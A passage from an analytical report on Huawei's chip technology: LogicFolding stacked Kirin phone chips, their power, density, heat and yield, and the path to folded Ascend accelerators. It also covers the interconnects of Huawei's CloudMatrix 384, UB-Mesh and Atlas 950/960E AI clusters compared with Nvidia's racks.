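| Other advanced logic chips | about 10 µm | – | 10,000 | under 1 million per 100 mm² |
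| Kirin of 2026 | 1.5 µm | 2.1 | 440,000 | 50 million |
| Kirin of 2027 | 1 µm | 1.4 | 1 million | over 100 million |
| Goal within three years | 720 nm | 1 | 1.9 million | over 200 million |

The figures for whole chips agree with the size of the Kirin 9050 Pro. Each of its dies measures about 121 mm², which leaves room for 54 million links at a pitch of 1.5 µm, though only 10% to 15% of them carry signals. Xu Songyu, a Huawei product manager, told 雷峰网 that the company already has samples of the 2027 chip and that its tests have so far met expectations (*首款韬定律逻辑折叠芯片量产，麒麟9050让华为旗舰手机玩出什么新花样？*).

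Huawei bonds whole wafers because the pitch is so fine, even though it then cannot pick out the good dies first. According to He Tingbo, machines that place single dies are accurate only to about a micrometre, while whole-wafer bonding can use the much finer alignment of lithography.

Spare connections are also essential. She reports that fewer than 100 TSVs in a million fail and that the chip can repair 99.9% of the failures. Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that a teardown by the Chinese review channel Geekerwan found about 80,000 TSVs. At 100 failures per million, each chip would have about eight bad TSVs. Almost no chip would work without repair, but more than 99% would work with it.

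### Shorter wires and a smaller clock network

A square circuit block of 1 mm² has straight wires up to 1 mm long. Splitting it over two layers of 0.5 mm² each shortens its sides to 0.71 mm, so the wires across the block become 29% shorter, while the step between layers adds only a few micrometres. Huawei's measurements come close to this estimate. In her May paper, He Tingbo reports about 30% less wire on one processor core, and in her September paper she reports reductions of 20% for typical cores and up to 70% for some critical paths.

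A critical path is the slowest route a signal must complete within one clock cycle. It limits the speed of the whole block, so folding helps most there. A typical critical path runs between a CPU core and its nearest caches, according to Xu. Placing the caches directly under the core shortens this path.

Folding also improves the clock network, which carries a timing signal to every storage element in a block. In one block, folding shortened the clock wiring by 28% and reduced the number of clock buffers from 43,600 to 19,000. This saves a good deal of energy because the clock keeps switching even when much of the other circuitry is idle. The signal should also reach every element at nearly the same moment. In one core, folding reduced the differences in arrival time by 25%, so designers could leave less of each cycle as a safety margin.

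Folding adds some resistance and capacitance at every bond and TSV, and designers have to keep other circuits away from the TSVs. In the Kirin 9050 Pro, these gaps take up about 8% of the lower die, according to Geekerwan. The two wafers may also come from different production batches, with transistors that switch at slightly different speeds, which makes it harder to synchronize the clock across both layers. Folding a circuit therefore helps only if the benefits of shorter wires and saved area outweigh the drawbacks of the added connections.

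### Power savings from wires and from voltage

He Tingbo's September paper compares the folded chip, which she calls Kirin 2026, with the single-layer Kirin 9030 Pro. The power density in the table is power per mm² of footprint, the area the stack covers seen from above. *Huawei’s new Kirin processor first to use LogicFolding tech, firm says* (Deng, 2026) gives the figure, presumably for the CPU core. The change in footprint is the change in power divided by the change in power density.

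| Block | Power at equal performance | Power density at equal performance | Implied footprint | Performance at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPU (AI processor) | −66% | −73% | +26% | +141% |
| GPU (graphics) | −58% | – | – | +42% |
| CPU performance core | −41% | −5.6% | −38% | +18% |
| DSP (signal processor) | −25% | +24% | −40% | – |

About 90% of a phone chip's power goes into switching, which follows the formula

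> P = α × C × V² × f

Here α is the share of the circuit that switches in each cycle, C the capacitance of its wires and transistors, V the voltage and f the clock frequency. Shorter wires reduce C, which lowers power in proportion. Lowering the voltage has a stronger effect because power is proportional to V².

The two effects can be separated for the NPU. It does the same 29 trillion operations per second as its predecessor, but at 0.55 V instead of 0.85 V. The lower voltage alone reduces the energy per operation to (0.55 ÷ 0.85)² = 0.42 of its old value. Since total power fell to 0.34, the capacitance switched per operation must have fallen to about 0.81:

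> 0.34 ≈ 0.42 (lower voltage) × 0.81 (less capacitance per operation)

The voltage thus saves 58%, and shorter wires save at most 19%, since changes to the NPU's design may account for some of that.

The voltage could fall so far because the new NPU has four large cores, while the old one had one large core and two small ones. With the work spread over more cores, the clock could run 63% slower, and a slower clock needs less voltage. A designer could do the same on an ordinary single-layer chip by giving the NPU more area. Folding made room for the cores, but the NPU's footprint still grew by 26%, so across two layers it may use 2.5 times as much silicon as the old one. He Tingbo writes that folding shrinks the NPU's footprint, which is hard to reconcile with her figures unless she means the footprint of each core. The GPU also gained twice as many compute units and twice the cache.

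The CPU core and DSP give a better idea of what folding does by itself, because both use at most about a quarter more silicon than before. He Tingbo reports that the CPU core's voltage is 0.2 V lower than its predecessor's. If the folded core ran at 0.9 V, Deng's test voltage, the lower voltage would account for a 33% saving and lower capacitance for another 12%. Part of the voltage cut is a benefit of folding, since transistors can switch more slowly when signals have less distance to cover. A saving of 25% to 41% is still impressive without a new manufacturing process, but it is much less than the NPU's 66%.

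### Independent tests of the phone

All of those measurements come from the executive responsible for the chip. Geekerwan tested the CPU independently with Geekbench 7, a standard benchmark. 快科技's *韬定律表现如何！麒麟9050完整性能测试* (2026) lists the scores:

| Chip | One core | All cores |
|---|---|---|
| Apple A19 Pro | 3,421 | 10,099 |
| MediaTek Dimensity 9400 | 2,520 | 8,571 |
| Kirin 9050 Pro | 1,813 | 8,159 |
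| Apple A17 Pro | 2,725 | 7,784 |
| Kirin 9030 Pro | 1,596 | 6,802 |

The folded chip is 14% faster than its predecessor on one core and 20% faster on all cores. Its top clock speed is 12.7% higher, which accounts for nearly all of the single-core gain. The scores may somewhat understate the chip's performance, because Huawei's operating system limited the clock during the test and the chip was in a thin folding phone with limited cooling. 快科技 estimates the true performance is 10% to 15% higher.

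Geekerwan also found that the CPU used over 30% less power than its predecessor at the same clock speed. This supports Huawei's figure of 41%, although the two tests used different conditions. The investment research firm Bernstein concluded that Huawei had cut its lag behind Apple in phone chips from about four years to three, according to 快科技's *华为麒麟9050 Pro多核反超A17 Pro，差距缩至3年* (2026).

The GPU and NPU figures have less support. In November, Huawei reported a 45% improvement in GPU efficiency, according to 凤凰网科技's *华为详解麒麟9050系列* (2026). That is less than the 58% power saving in the September paper. He Tingbo measured the 58% saving on the most demanding frame of one game, so the 45% figure is probably more typical. None of the independent results covers the NPU, the part most like an Ascend chip.

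### Counting the transistors

Huawei says that folding raised transistor density from 155 million to 238 million per mm², a gain of 53.5% that He Tingbo rounds to 55%. But Huawei calculates the higher figure by dividing the transistors in both layers by the area of one. Counting the area of both layers, the average is 119 million per mm², less than in the single-layer chip. Folding fits more transistors into a given footprint without letting SMIC get more of them from a wafer.

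The May paper also explains why Huawei's density figures are higher than other people's. It uses the formula

> density = 2 ÷ (gate pitch × cell height)

which counts two transistors for each gate position in a cell. With the dimensions that Ahmad and Wagner measured on SMIC's N+3 process, 57 nm and 228 nm, the result is 154 MTr/mm², almost exactly Huawei's 155. The formula is therefore a more likely reason for the gap with their figure of 113 than a count that includes memory cells. It also assumes that cells fill the entire die, while in Huawei's phone chips they fill 68% of it.

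Two full layers of N+3 would reach about 310 MTr/mm² by this formula. The second layer of the Kirin 9050 Pro adds only 83 MTr/mm², or 54% of what a full N+3 layer would add. One reason may be that the lower die uses the older N+2 process, as Geekerwan's teardown suggests, though neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this.

The Kirin 9050 Pro uses a lot of silicon for its performance. According to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), photographs by the analysis firm Kurnal Insights show two dies of 120.65 mm² each. Together they total 241 mm², about 1.7 times the area of the Kirin 9030 Pro. SMIC's advanced wafers are scarce, so the extra silicon would matter even more for an accelerator with several large dies.

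### How much logic the chip folds

The photographs also raise doubts about the name. Kurnal describes one die as logic and the other as cache and other fast memory. *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026) likewise describes the lower die as mostly cache and input/output circuits. The American company AMD has sold processors with a separate cache die for years under the name 3D V-Cache.

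Huawei's version is more finely divided than AMD's. In Bùi's account of the teardown, every major block spans both dies. Most of the main CPU core's arithmetic units are on the upper die, and its first- and second-level caches are on the lower one, directly beneath the circuits that read and write data. The GPU, NPU and modem follow the same pattern. A core uses its first-level cache constantly, so putting that cache on a different die from the arithmetic units would slow the core down if the connections between the dies were sparse.

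The Kirin 9050 Pro mainly shows that Huawei can place cache under logic at a very fine pitch. He Tingbo defines LogicFolding broadly enough to include this, as the division of "digital, analog, and memory circuits" between layers. She also calls the first version deliberately conservative, with folding only along selected critical paths. The chip offers much less evidence about stacking two layers of busy arithmetic units, which would add the most computing power to an Ascend chip.

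### Heat in a stack

Many engineers objected that stacked logic would overheat, because heat from the layer further from the cooler has to pass through the other one. He Tingbo answers that a folded chip produces less heat because it uses less power for the same work. She adds that designers can place the hottest blocks where heat escapes most easily, and never put one hot spot directly above another. She says the lower layer then runs only a few degrees warmer than the upper one.

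The first answer holds only while the chip does no more work than its predecessor. Even then, the DSP's power density rose, because its footprint shrank faster than its power. She reports that the 2027 version has solved this, using 47% less power than the single-layer DSP at a lower power density. At full speed, the power density of the NPU, GPU and CPU also rises above the old chip's. The 0.7 V she gives for the NPU at full speed implies about 32% more power and about 5% higher power density.

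A phone can handle a small increase like that because it rarely runs at full speed for long. The Kirin's layer placement also helps, since cache usually produces less heat per mm² than arithmetic units. An accelerator, however, may run close to its limit for weeks during training. Bernstein lists heat and yield as unsolved problems for mass production.

### Why a phone chip is the easy case

In a two-layer stack, both dies have to work, so the low yield of large dies counts twice. The table extends Epoch AI's example of a phone die with a 70% yield to stacks:

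| Size of each die | One die works | Both dies work | Working stacks from two wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² | 70% | 49% | about 225 |
| 400 mm² (as in the Ascend 950) | 35% | 12% | about 18 |
| 800 mm² | 12% | 1.6% | about 1 |

The last column also takes into account that fewer large dies fit on a wafer. None of the figures includes failures in bonding.

The loss comes from the amount of silicon in each stack, not from the stacking itself. If Huawei split a 400 mm² die into two layers of 200 mm², 35% of the stacks would work, the same share as for the original die. Each stack would take up less space in the package than the original die but have no more transistors. Huawei can switch off defective cores and repair faulty cache with spare cells, so the real losses should be smaller than in the table. They would still be far greater for a large accelerator than for a phone chip.

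Cooling is also harder for an AI accelerator than for a phone chip. Epoch AI estimates that a phone chip uses perhaps 10 W and an Ascend chip uses hundreds. Spread over the Kirin's footprint, 10 W is 0.08 W per mm². An accelerator that used 400 W over 800 mm² would produce about six times as much heat per mm², although data centres have much better cooling than phones. The power also has to enter through the lower layer, so that layer needs more TSVs and has less room for circuits.

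Phones let Huawei practise stacking on a small, cool chip that can sell in the millions. For now, Huawei uses the Kirin 9050 Pro only in its most expensive models, while the standard Mate 90 and the Mate 90 Pro have single-layer chips. One analyst quoted by IT之家 took this as a sign of low yield after packaging, but Huawei may want to set its top phones apart. He Tingbo gives a yield of about 100% with spare connections, but this probably refers to the bonding step alone. Xu said only that Huawei would improve yield with its partners.

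### From two layers to the first folded Ascend

Huawei plans to increase the transistor density of its phone chips slowly at first, from 238 MTr/mm² in 2026 to 292 in 2030, and then sharply to 400 in 2031. It calls the 2031 density equivalent to a 1.4 nm process. The comparison covers only density per footprint, and Epoch AI expects such a chip to fall short of a real 1.4 nm chip in power efficiency, yield and cost.

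By Huawei's formula, two layers of N+3 cannot reach 400. Two full layers of SMIC's next process, N+4, would reach about 374 if it has the dimensions that Ahmad and Wagner project. Two layers of N+5 would reach 444, and three layers of N+3 would reach about 460. The target therefore requires either a process that SMIC has not yet developed or a third layer.

Adding a third layer is a bigger change than adding a second. Two wafers can be bonded face to face, with their wiring in direct contact, but a third has to connect through the silicon of its neighbour. TSVs must then carry signals between layers as well as power. Their pitch is just under 6 µm, compared with 1.5 µm for the bonds. He Tingbo wants the TSVs to reach deeper into the wiring, which would free more than 30% of the upper wiring for other signals.

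Research on a different kind of stacking suggests why extra layers may bring smaller gains than expected. In *Breaking the Myth of Four-Tier Stacked Transistors for Logic*, Jin, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated cells with transistors stacked four high instead of two. The cells were nominally 40% smaller, but a small processor core built from them shrank by only 12.8% and ran 10.9% slower at the same power. The wiring needed to reach the buried transistors added resistance and capacitance, and many cells left some of the four positions empty. These percentages do not apply to LogicFolding, which joins finished wafers that each have their own wiring instead of stacking transistors within one cell on a single wafer. But Huawei's method faces a similar trade-off between density and vertical wiring.

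Export controls also hinder stacking three layers more than stacking two. According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies can freely buy machines that bond whole wafers, made mainly by EV Group of Austria, and machines that place single dies, made by firms such as Besi of the Netherlands. They can also buy most polishing equipment. But the tools for making TSVs are restricted, and they become more important with every added layer. Besi made 45% of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. The Chinese toolmaker Naura introduced its own hybrid bonder in March 2026.

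Design software may hold Huawei back more than bonding machines do. Current programs optimise one flat die at a time. Full folding needs software that can place each cell on any layer and check the timing of paths that cross between layers. Huawei has its own preliminary tools, and He Tingbo calls better ones the most important investment of the next decade.

The first folded Ascend will be the 990, around 2030. Until then, He Tingbo writes, Ascend chips will rely on chiplets and on stacking with solder bumps or coarser hybrid bonds, so some simpler stacking may arrive earlier. Folding logic alone would also worsen the imbalance between a chip's arithmetic and its connections. Arithmetic capacity grows with the chip's area, but connections to memory and other chips run through its edges. Doubling a die's width and height quadruples its area but only doubles its edge, and a second layer of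 logic adds arithmetic without adding any edge. She therefore wants to bond memory directly to the face of the logic and bring in power from the back.

Nvidia is likely to stack logic in its AI chips sooner than Huawei. Its Feynman chips, expected in 2028, will reportedly combine stacked dies with TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process. If both layers use that process, Epoch AI estimates that the chips will have more than 500 million transistors per mm² of footprint, compared with 137 million for the single-layer Ascend of the same year. Nvidia's lead in density would then grow from about twofold to nearly fourfold, two years before Huawei's first folded accelerator.

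## Connecting thousands of weaker chips

Folded Ascend chips are years away, so for now Huawei makes up for slower chips mostly by connecting more of them, as in its 384-chip CloudMatrix system of 2025. Whether the extra chips help depends on how much data they exchange and how far it travels.

### Which work gains from a larger domain

Developers can divide a model over many chips in several ways, and some cause far more traffic than others. Liao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UB-Mesh*, a paper by Huawei engineers, analysed the training of an in-house mixture-of-experts model with two trillion weights:

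| Method | What the chips divide | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | Each matrix multiplication | 52.9% |
| Sequence parallelism | A long text | 44.1% |
| Expert parallelism | The experts in each layer | 1.5% |
| Data parallelism | The training data, with a full copy of the model for each group of chips | 1.3% |
| Pipeline parallelism | The layers | 0.1% |

The first two methods cause 97% of the traffic. Tensor parallelism usually involves only 8 to 64 chips, so software can keep most of its traffic on short links by assigning the work to neighbouring chips. If those chips are in distant cabinets, they repeatedly wait for slower links, and adding more chips may do little to speed up the work.

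Expert parallelism is where a large domain helps most. Take a model with 256 experts in each layer that sends every token to eight of them, as DeepSeek-V3 does, and suppose that each chip serves 32 users during decode:

| Chips sharing the experts | Experts per chip in each layer | Tokens per expert in each pass |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 8 |
| 64 | 4 | 64 |
| 256 | 1 | 256 |

Each chip does the same amount of arithmetic in all three cases, but with 256 chips, each one reads the weights of only one expert per layer and uses them for 256 tokens. A 950DT needs only about 130 tokens per read to keep its arithmetic units busy in FP8. Each chip also has more memory left for KV caches.

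In return, the chips have to send tokens to one another in every layer. In this example, each chip sends about 1.8 MB of token data per layer in FP8, and the results are twice that size because they are in BF16. At 400 GB/s, the speed of CloudMatrix's internal network, both transfers take about 14 microseconds, or 0.8 milliseconds over DeepSeek-V3's 58 expert layers. Between separate CloudMatrix systems, where each chip has only 50 GB/s, they would take 6.4 milliseconds. Every user would wait that much longer for each token unless the chips could compute during the transfers.

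Epoch AI adds that the messages in this kind of work are very small, so how many a chip can send and receive per second matters more than the bandwidth of any single link. That suits Huawei's systems, which have many links of moderate speed.

Huawei's main argument for using large domains in training is that they raise utilisation. 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026) reports that communication takes more than 40% of the training time in a cluster of 100,000 chips built from ordinary servers. In Huawei's simulation, replacing eight-chip servers with 4,096-chip domains raised utilisation 2.75-fold. Another Huawei executive gave a smaller gain, from 20% to 35%, according to 李's *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达* (2026).

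A simple limit helps to judge these figures. If communication takes a share c of the time, removing all of it speeds up training by at most

> maximum gain = 1 ÷ (1 − c)

With c at 40%, the limit is 1.67. The increase from 20% to 35% is a factor of 1.75, which requires c to be at least 43% and is consistent with "more than 40%". A factor of 2.75 requires c to be at least 64%, so the larger claim probably depends on a much worse starting point or includes other improvements.

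### UnifiedBus and shared memory

In conventional AI systems, processors use one protocol (PCIe) to reach the accelerators, accelerators use another (such as Nvidia's NVLink) among themselves, and a third (InfiniBand or Ethernet) connects the servers. Converting data between these protocols adds delay. Huawei's UnifiedBus replaces all three. Accelerators, ordinary processors and switches use the same controller design, so Huawei can divide a chip's links between them as the system requires. Huawei began the research in 2019 and published the version 2.0 specifications in September 2025, according to Xu.

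UnifiedBus also lets a chip address memory elsewhere in the system. On an ordinary network, software on one machine packs data into a message and software on the other unpacks it. With shared addressing, a read works as follows:

1. A program on one chip issues a load instruction with an address.
2. The chip's controller recognises from the address which pod, cabinet and board hold the data.
3. It sends the request there, through other chips or switches if necessary.
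4. The controller at the other end fetches the data from its own memory and returns it, without involving a program on that chip.

Chips can also write to remote memory in this way, or update a shared counter without interfering with one another. For large transfers, UnifiedBus has separate read, write and message operations that run in the background. Liao and colleagues also describe a small coprocessor in the controller that adds up results from several chips as they arrive. This keeps the addition off the compute cores and avoids some copying in HBM.

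The Atlas 950 version that Huawei showed in July 2026 has a round-trip delay of 3 microseconds and 256 TB of shared address space, exactly what a 48-bit address can cover. That space is enough for the HBM of 1,024 950DTs (about 147 TB) plus other memory, but the 8,192-chip version would have 1,152 TB of HBM and need longer addresses.

Remote memory is still much slower than local memory. At the 950's estimated clock of 1.65 GHz, a core that waited 3 microseconds for one number would lose about 5,000 cycles. With that delay, keeping a 1 TB/s link busy requires a chip to have about 3 MB of data requested but not yet received. Programs therefore have to request data well in advance, and performance still depends on where the software puts the data.

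### The CloudMatrix 384

Huawei sells the hardware as the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD. CloudMatrix384 is the cloud service that runs on it, but most people use the name for the machine as well. Twelve cabinets hold 32 Ascend 910C chips each, and four more in the middle of the row hold switches.

The network is non-blocking, so all 384 chips can send at full speed at once, whichever chips they send to. Epoch AI puts that speed at 400 GB/s per chip in each direction. Xu said the 950's 2 TB/s is 2.5 times the 910C's bandwidth, which implies 800 GB/s for the 910C, or 400 GB/s each way if both of his figures combine the two directions. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, a SemiAnalysis analysis by Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), uses a lower figure of 2,800 gigabits per second, or 350 GB/s.

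Copper cables cannot carry such fast signals across a row of 16 cabinets, so Huawei uses optical links. At each end of a link, a small module called a transceiver converts between electrical and optical signals. The system has 6,912 transceivers, or 18 per chip. Patel and colleagues rate them at 400 gigabits per second, while *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, from Tom's Hardware, gives 800. The lower figure fits better, because seven 400-gigabit links per chip provide exactly 2,800 gigabits per second. With a transceiver at each end, those seven links also account for the 14 transceivers per chip in the SemiAnalysis subtitle. The other four per chip are presumably for other connections, including the slower network to other systems.

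Sources also differ on whether any copper remains. SemiAnalysis reports none, while Epoch AI describes copper inside the cabinets and optical links between them.

In 2022 Nvidia announced a similar system, with 256 H100s and two tiers of switches, but never put it into production. According to Patel and colleagues, it was too expensive, used too much power and was unreliable because of all the transceivers. Huawei accepted these drawbacks because it had no access to a stronger chip.

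### Power and performance against Nvidia's racks

SemiAnalysis compared the CloudMatrix 384 with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 in April 2025. Tom's Hardware reproduces the figures:

| | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 384 | 5.3 |
| BF16 throughput | 180 PFLOPS | 300 PFLOPS | 1.7 |
| HBM capacity | 13.8 TB | 49.2 TB | 3.6 |
| HBM bandwidth | 576 TB/s | 1,229 TB/s | 2.1 |
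| Total scale-up bandwidth, each way | 65 TB/s | 134 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Power of the whole system | 145 kW | 559 kW | 3.9 |

Each 910C has about a third of the throughput of Nvidia's chip, but Huawei uses more than five times as many. The cost shows up in power. Dividing power by throughput gives the energy per operation, in picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule):

> GB200 NVL72: 145 kW ÷ 180 PFLOPS ≈ 0.81 pJ per operation
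>
> CloudMatrix 384: 559 kW ÷ 300 PFLOPS ≈ 1.86 pJ per operation

The CloudMatrix therefore uses 2.3 times as much energy per operation at peak speed. It also uses 1.8 times as much power per TB/s of memory bandwidth and 1.1 times as much per TB of memory capacity.

The SemiAnalysis article gives two other ratios, 2.6 in its subtitle and 2.5 in its text. The text puts the CloudMatrix's total power at 4.1 times Nvidia's, and 4.1 ÷ 1.67 is about 2.5, so the 2.5 comes from a slightly different power estimate. A ratio of 2.6 would require total power about 4.3 times Nvidia's. The article does not explain the difference, but all three ratios probably come from successive estimates of the same two machines.

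This comparison is now out of date. The Blackwell Ultra chip in Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 reaches 13.5 PFLOPS in FP4, so the rack reaches about 970 PFLOPS. The 910C does not support FP4, so the CloudMatrix remains at 300 PFLOPS. For models that work well in FP4, one Nvidia rack now has more than three times the peak throughput of Huawei's sixteen racks.

Epoch AI lists Nvidia's next rack, the Rubin NVL72, for the second half of 2026. It doubles the bandwidth to 1.8 TB/s per chip, and Nvidia claims 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt. In 2025, Xu said that an 8-EFLOPS Huawei system would have 6.7 times the Rubin rack's computing power, which implies about 1.2 EFLOPS at FP8 for the rack. Nvidia then called it the NVL144 because it counted the two dies in each chip separately.

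### UB-Mesh and the Atlas 950

Huawei planned to compensate for its weaker chips with the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which would connect up to 8,192 Ascend 950DTs and provide 8 EFLOPS in FP8. Xu's plan called for 128 compute cabinets and 32 communications cabinets occupying 1,000 m². A non-blocking network of that size would need an enormous number of switches and transceivers, so Huawei gave up equal bandwidth between all chips.

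The underlying design, UB-Mesh, builds the network in levels:

1. Eight chips on a board each have a direct link to the other seven.
2. A cabinet holds eight boards, and each chip also has a direct link to the chip in the same position on each of the other seven boards. This makes 14 direct neighbours. A message to any of the other 49 chips in the cabinet passes through one chip on the way.
3. Sixteen cabinets form a four-by-four grid, in which each cabinet has direct links to the three others in its row and the three others in its column. Together they hold 1,024 chips and make up a pod.
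4. Large switches connect eight pods, for 8,192 chips in all.

The bandwidth at each level follows from the paper's figures. Each chip has 72 lanes, of which 16 lead out of the cabinet, so a cabinet with 64 chips has 1,024 outgoing lanes. Six links to other cabinets, with 128 lanes each, use 768 of them. This would leave 256 lanes for the switches between pods, or four per chip. If the Ascend 950 spreads its 1 TB/s evenly over 72 lanes, each carries about 14 GB/s:

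| Traffic | Lanes per chip | Bandwidth per chip, each way |
|---|---|---|
| Within the cabinet (64 chips) | 56 | 0.78 TB/s |
| Between cabinets in a pod (1,024 chips) | 12 | 0.17 TB/s |
| Between pods (8,192 chips) | 4 | 0.06 TB/s |

The 1 TB/s in Huawei's specifications is therefore injection bandwidth, the total a chip can send over all its links. The bandwidth between two particular chips is much lower. If the 56 lanes inside the cabinet are split equally among 14 neighbours, a direct link carries only about 56 GB/s. A chip can send up to about 390 GB/s to one neighbour by relaying data through the other six chips on their board, but only when those links are free. In a GB300 NVL72, any chip can send to any other at the full 900 GB/s.

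Xu's total of 16 PB/s for the Atlas 950 is also the combined injection bandwidth of all 8,192 chips, counting both directions. He found it 62 times higher than that of Nvidia's rack. By the calculation above, only about 0.5 PB/s each way could pass between pods. Epoch AI points out that Huawei has not published the actual bandwidth between pairs of chips or between halves of the system.

A GB300 has 0.1 TB/s of bandwidth per chip outside its rack. On these figures, Nvidia's network is better for groups of up to 72 chips and Huawei's is better for groups of several hundred to 1,024, but Huawei's advantage disappears in larger groups.

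The product may divide its bandwidth differently from the paper's design. That design uses electrical cables for distances of up to about 10 metres, whereas Xu described optical links between all cabinets. 陶 (2026), in *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*, also reports optical switches in the cabinets, which the paper's design does not include.

### What the mesh saves

Liao and colleagues compared UB-Mesh with a Clos network, in which layers of switches give every chip full bandwidth to every other chip. They simulated training on 8,192 chips, using software they had checked against prototype hardware. With a mesh inside the cabinets, training ran at 93% to 96% of the speed it reached with switches. Also replacing the switches between cabinets changed the speed by at most 0.7% for the models they tested. When they increased the number of chips 64-fold, each chip kept more than 95% of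 its speed.

The savings are much larger than these losses. UB-Mesh needs 98% fewer large switches and 93% fewer optical modules, and the network's share of the purchase cost falls from 67% to 20%. If the rest of the system costs the same, a system that used to cost 100 now costs about 41:

> (100 − 67) ÷ (1 − 0.20) ≈ 41

This agrees with the paper's 2.46-fold reduction. After adding the cost of electricity and maintenance and allowing for the slower training, the researchers calculate 2.04 times as much performance for the same money.

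Much of that advantage comes from comparing UB-Mesh with a Clos network that gives all 8,192 chips their full bandwidth, which few customers would pay for. A cheaper design that keeps the mesh inside the cabinets and uses switches only between them would cost just 18% more to buy than UB-Mesh. All the prices are Huawei's internal estimates, and optical links between all cabinets would presumably cost more than the cables in the paper.

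The simulated workloads also suit a mesh, since most of their traffic stays between neighbours. A model with hundreds of small experts spread over several pods would send a much larger share of its traffic over the low-bandwidth upper levels. The researchers propose splitting such traffic over several paths, but they do not report results for such a model.

### From 8,192 chips to 1,024

Huawei has shipped the Atlas 950, but apparently only in a much smaller version than planned. It presented the system outside China in March 2026 (Huawei, 2026) and first showed a working machine in public in July. According to 凤凰网科技's *华为昇腾950超节点真机亮相WAIC 2026，1024卡集群部署* (2026), that machine had 1,024 chips in 16 compute cabinets and a speed of 1 EFLOPS in FP8. Huawei still gave 8,192 chips as the maximum.

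In September, Huawei said that the Atlas 950 was in commercial use at scale. *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (董 and 白, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, gave the system's maximum size as 1,024 chips. By late November, China Telecom had Atlas 950 systems in a pool of about 10,000 chips, according to 中财网. Ten separate 1,024-chip systems would provide that many. No public report describes a delivery of the 8,192-chip version, which was due in the fourth quarter.

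At 1,024 chips, the Atlas 950 is one pod of the UB-Mesh design, so it does not need the narrow links between pods. But its 16 compute cabinets together deliver 1 EFLOPS in FP8, slightly less than the 1.2 EFLOPS implied for a single Nvidia Rubin rack.

It is also unclear which chips the early systems contain. Huawei designed the Atlas 950 around the 950DT, which was probably still scarce in September, but it also offers the 950PR in SuperPoD servers.

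The older 384-chip system is far more common. Huawei had deployed more than 300 by September 2025, over 750 by July 2026 and over 1,000 by September 2026. Each system holds at most 384 chips, so 1,000 of them would contain up to 384,000. 董 gives the 1,000 figure for the Atlas 950, whereas 财经网 and TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) give it for the 910C, which fits the earlier counts.

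### The Atlas 960E and near-packaged optics

In September 2026 Huawei announced the Atlas 960E SuperPoD, with up to 4,096 Ascend 960 chips. It is due to reach 8 EFLOPS in FP8, the same as the planned Atlas 950, which has twice as many chips (8,192).

The main change is to move the optics closer to the chip. Ordinary transceivers plug into the front of a switch, far from the chip that produces the signal. A fast electrical signal weakens on the way, and restoring it takes power and adds delay (ServerNews, *Huawei разработала модуль NPO с пропускной способностью до 7,2 Тбит/с*, 2026). Near-packaged optics (NPO) converts the signal to light within a few centimetres of the chip. A related method, co-packaged optics, puts the optical parts in the same package as the chip.

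Huawei's optical engine, Hi-ONE, carries 7.2 terabits per second over 36 channels of 200 gigabits, according to Telecompaper's *Huawei debuts 3.2 Tbps and 7.2 Tbps near-packaged optical transceivers*. The Atlas 960E uses 5,500 of these engines in place of 48,000 ordinary 800-gigabit modules, as newswit's *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (2026) reports. The capacities match:

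> 48,000 × 0.8 = 38,400 terabits per second
>
> 5,500 × 7.2 = 39,600 terabits per second

TechNode's figure of 40,000 modules would give only 32,000, so it is probably a mistake.

An optical link needs an engine at each end, so 5,500 engines can support about 19,800 terabits per second of links. If each of the Atlas 960E's 4,096 chips has the 1.1 terabytes per second each way of the 2025 plan, together they can send about 36,000 terabits per second. At most 55% of that bandwidth could then use optical links, and less if the data passes through several optical stages. The rest, at least 45%, would have to stay on copper between nearby chips. That is probably a smaller share than in the UB-Mesh paper's design, where only 22% of a chip's bandwidth leaves the cabinet.

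Huawei says that the new optics save more than 550 kW, which is about 134 W per chip, or 11.5 W for each module replaced. The CloudMatrix's 6,912 slower transceivers probably use less than this because they have simpler electronics, but even at 11.5 W each they would take only 79 kW of the system's 559 kW. Without them, the system would still use about twice as much energy per operation as the GB200 NVL72. Better optics can therefore close only a small part of the gap, and most of the rest must come from the chips and switches. Huawei has not given the total power of the Atlas 950 or 960E, so their energy per operation is unknown.

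The 2025 plan for this generation was much larger:

| System | Chips | FP8 throughput | Memory | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 950, as shown | 1,024 | 1 EFLOPS | – | In use since 2026 |
| Atlas 950, full plan | 8,192 | 8 EFLOPS | 1,152 TB | Fourth quarter of 2026 (planned) |
| Atlas 960E | 4,096 | 8 EFLOPS | about 1,000 TB | 2027 (planned) |
| Atlas 960, 2025 plan | 15,488 | 30 EFLOPS | 4,460 TB | Fourth quarter of 2027 (planned) |

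Huawei has not explained how the Atlas 960E relates to the 15,488-chip system. It may be a smaller model alongside that system, as its separate name suggests, or a replacement for it. *Представлен гигантский кластер Huawei Ascend 960 SuperPoD* (Jin, 2026) still gave 15,488 chips on the day of the announcement, but may only have repeated the old plan. Huawei's September announcement does not mention the larger system, and the Atlas 950 also came out well below its planned maximum. It therefore seems more likely that Huawei has replaced the larger system, or at least delayed it for a long time.

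Customers who need more chips can connect several Atlas 960Es into a cluster of up to 512,000 chips, or up to a million with a different network layout. These figures are design limits, and the links between the systems do not extend the scale-up domain.

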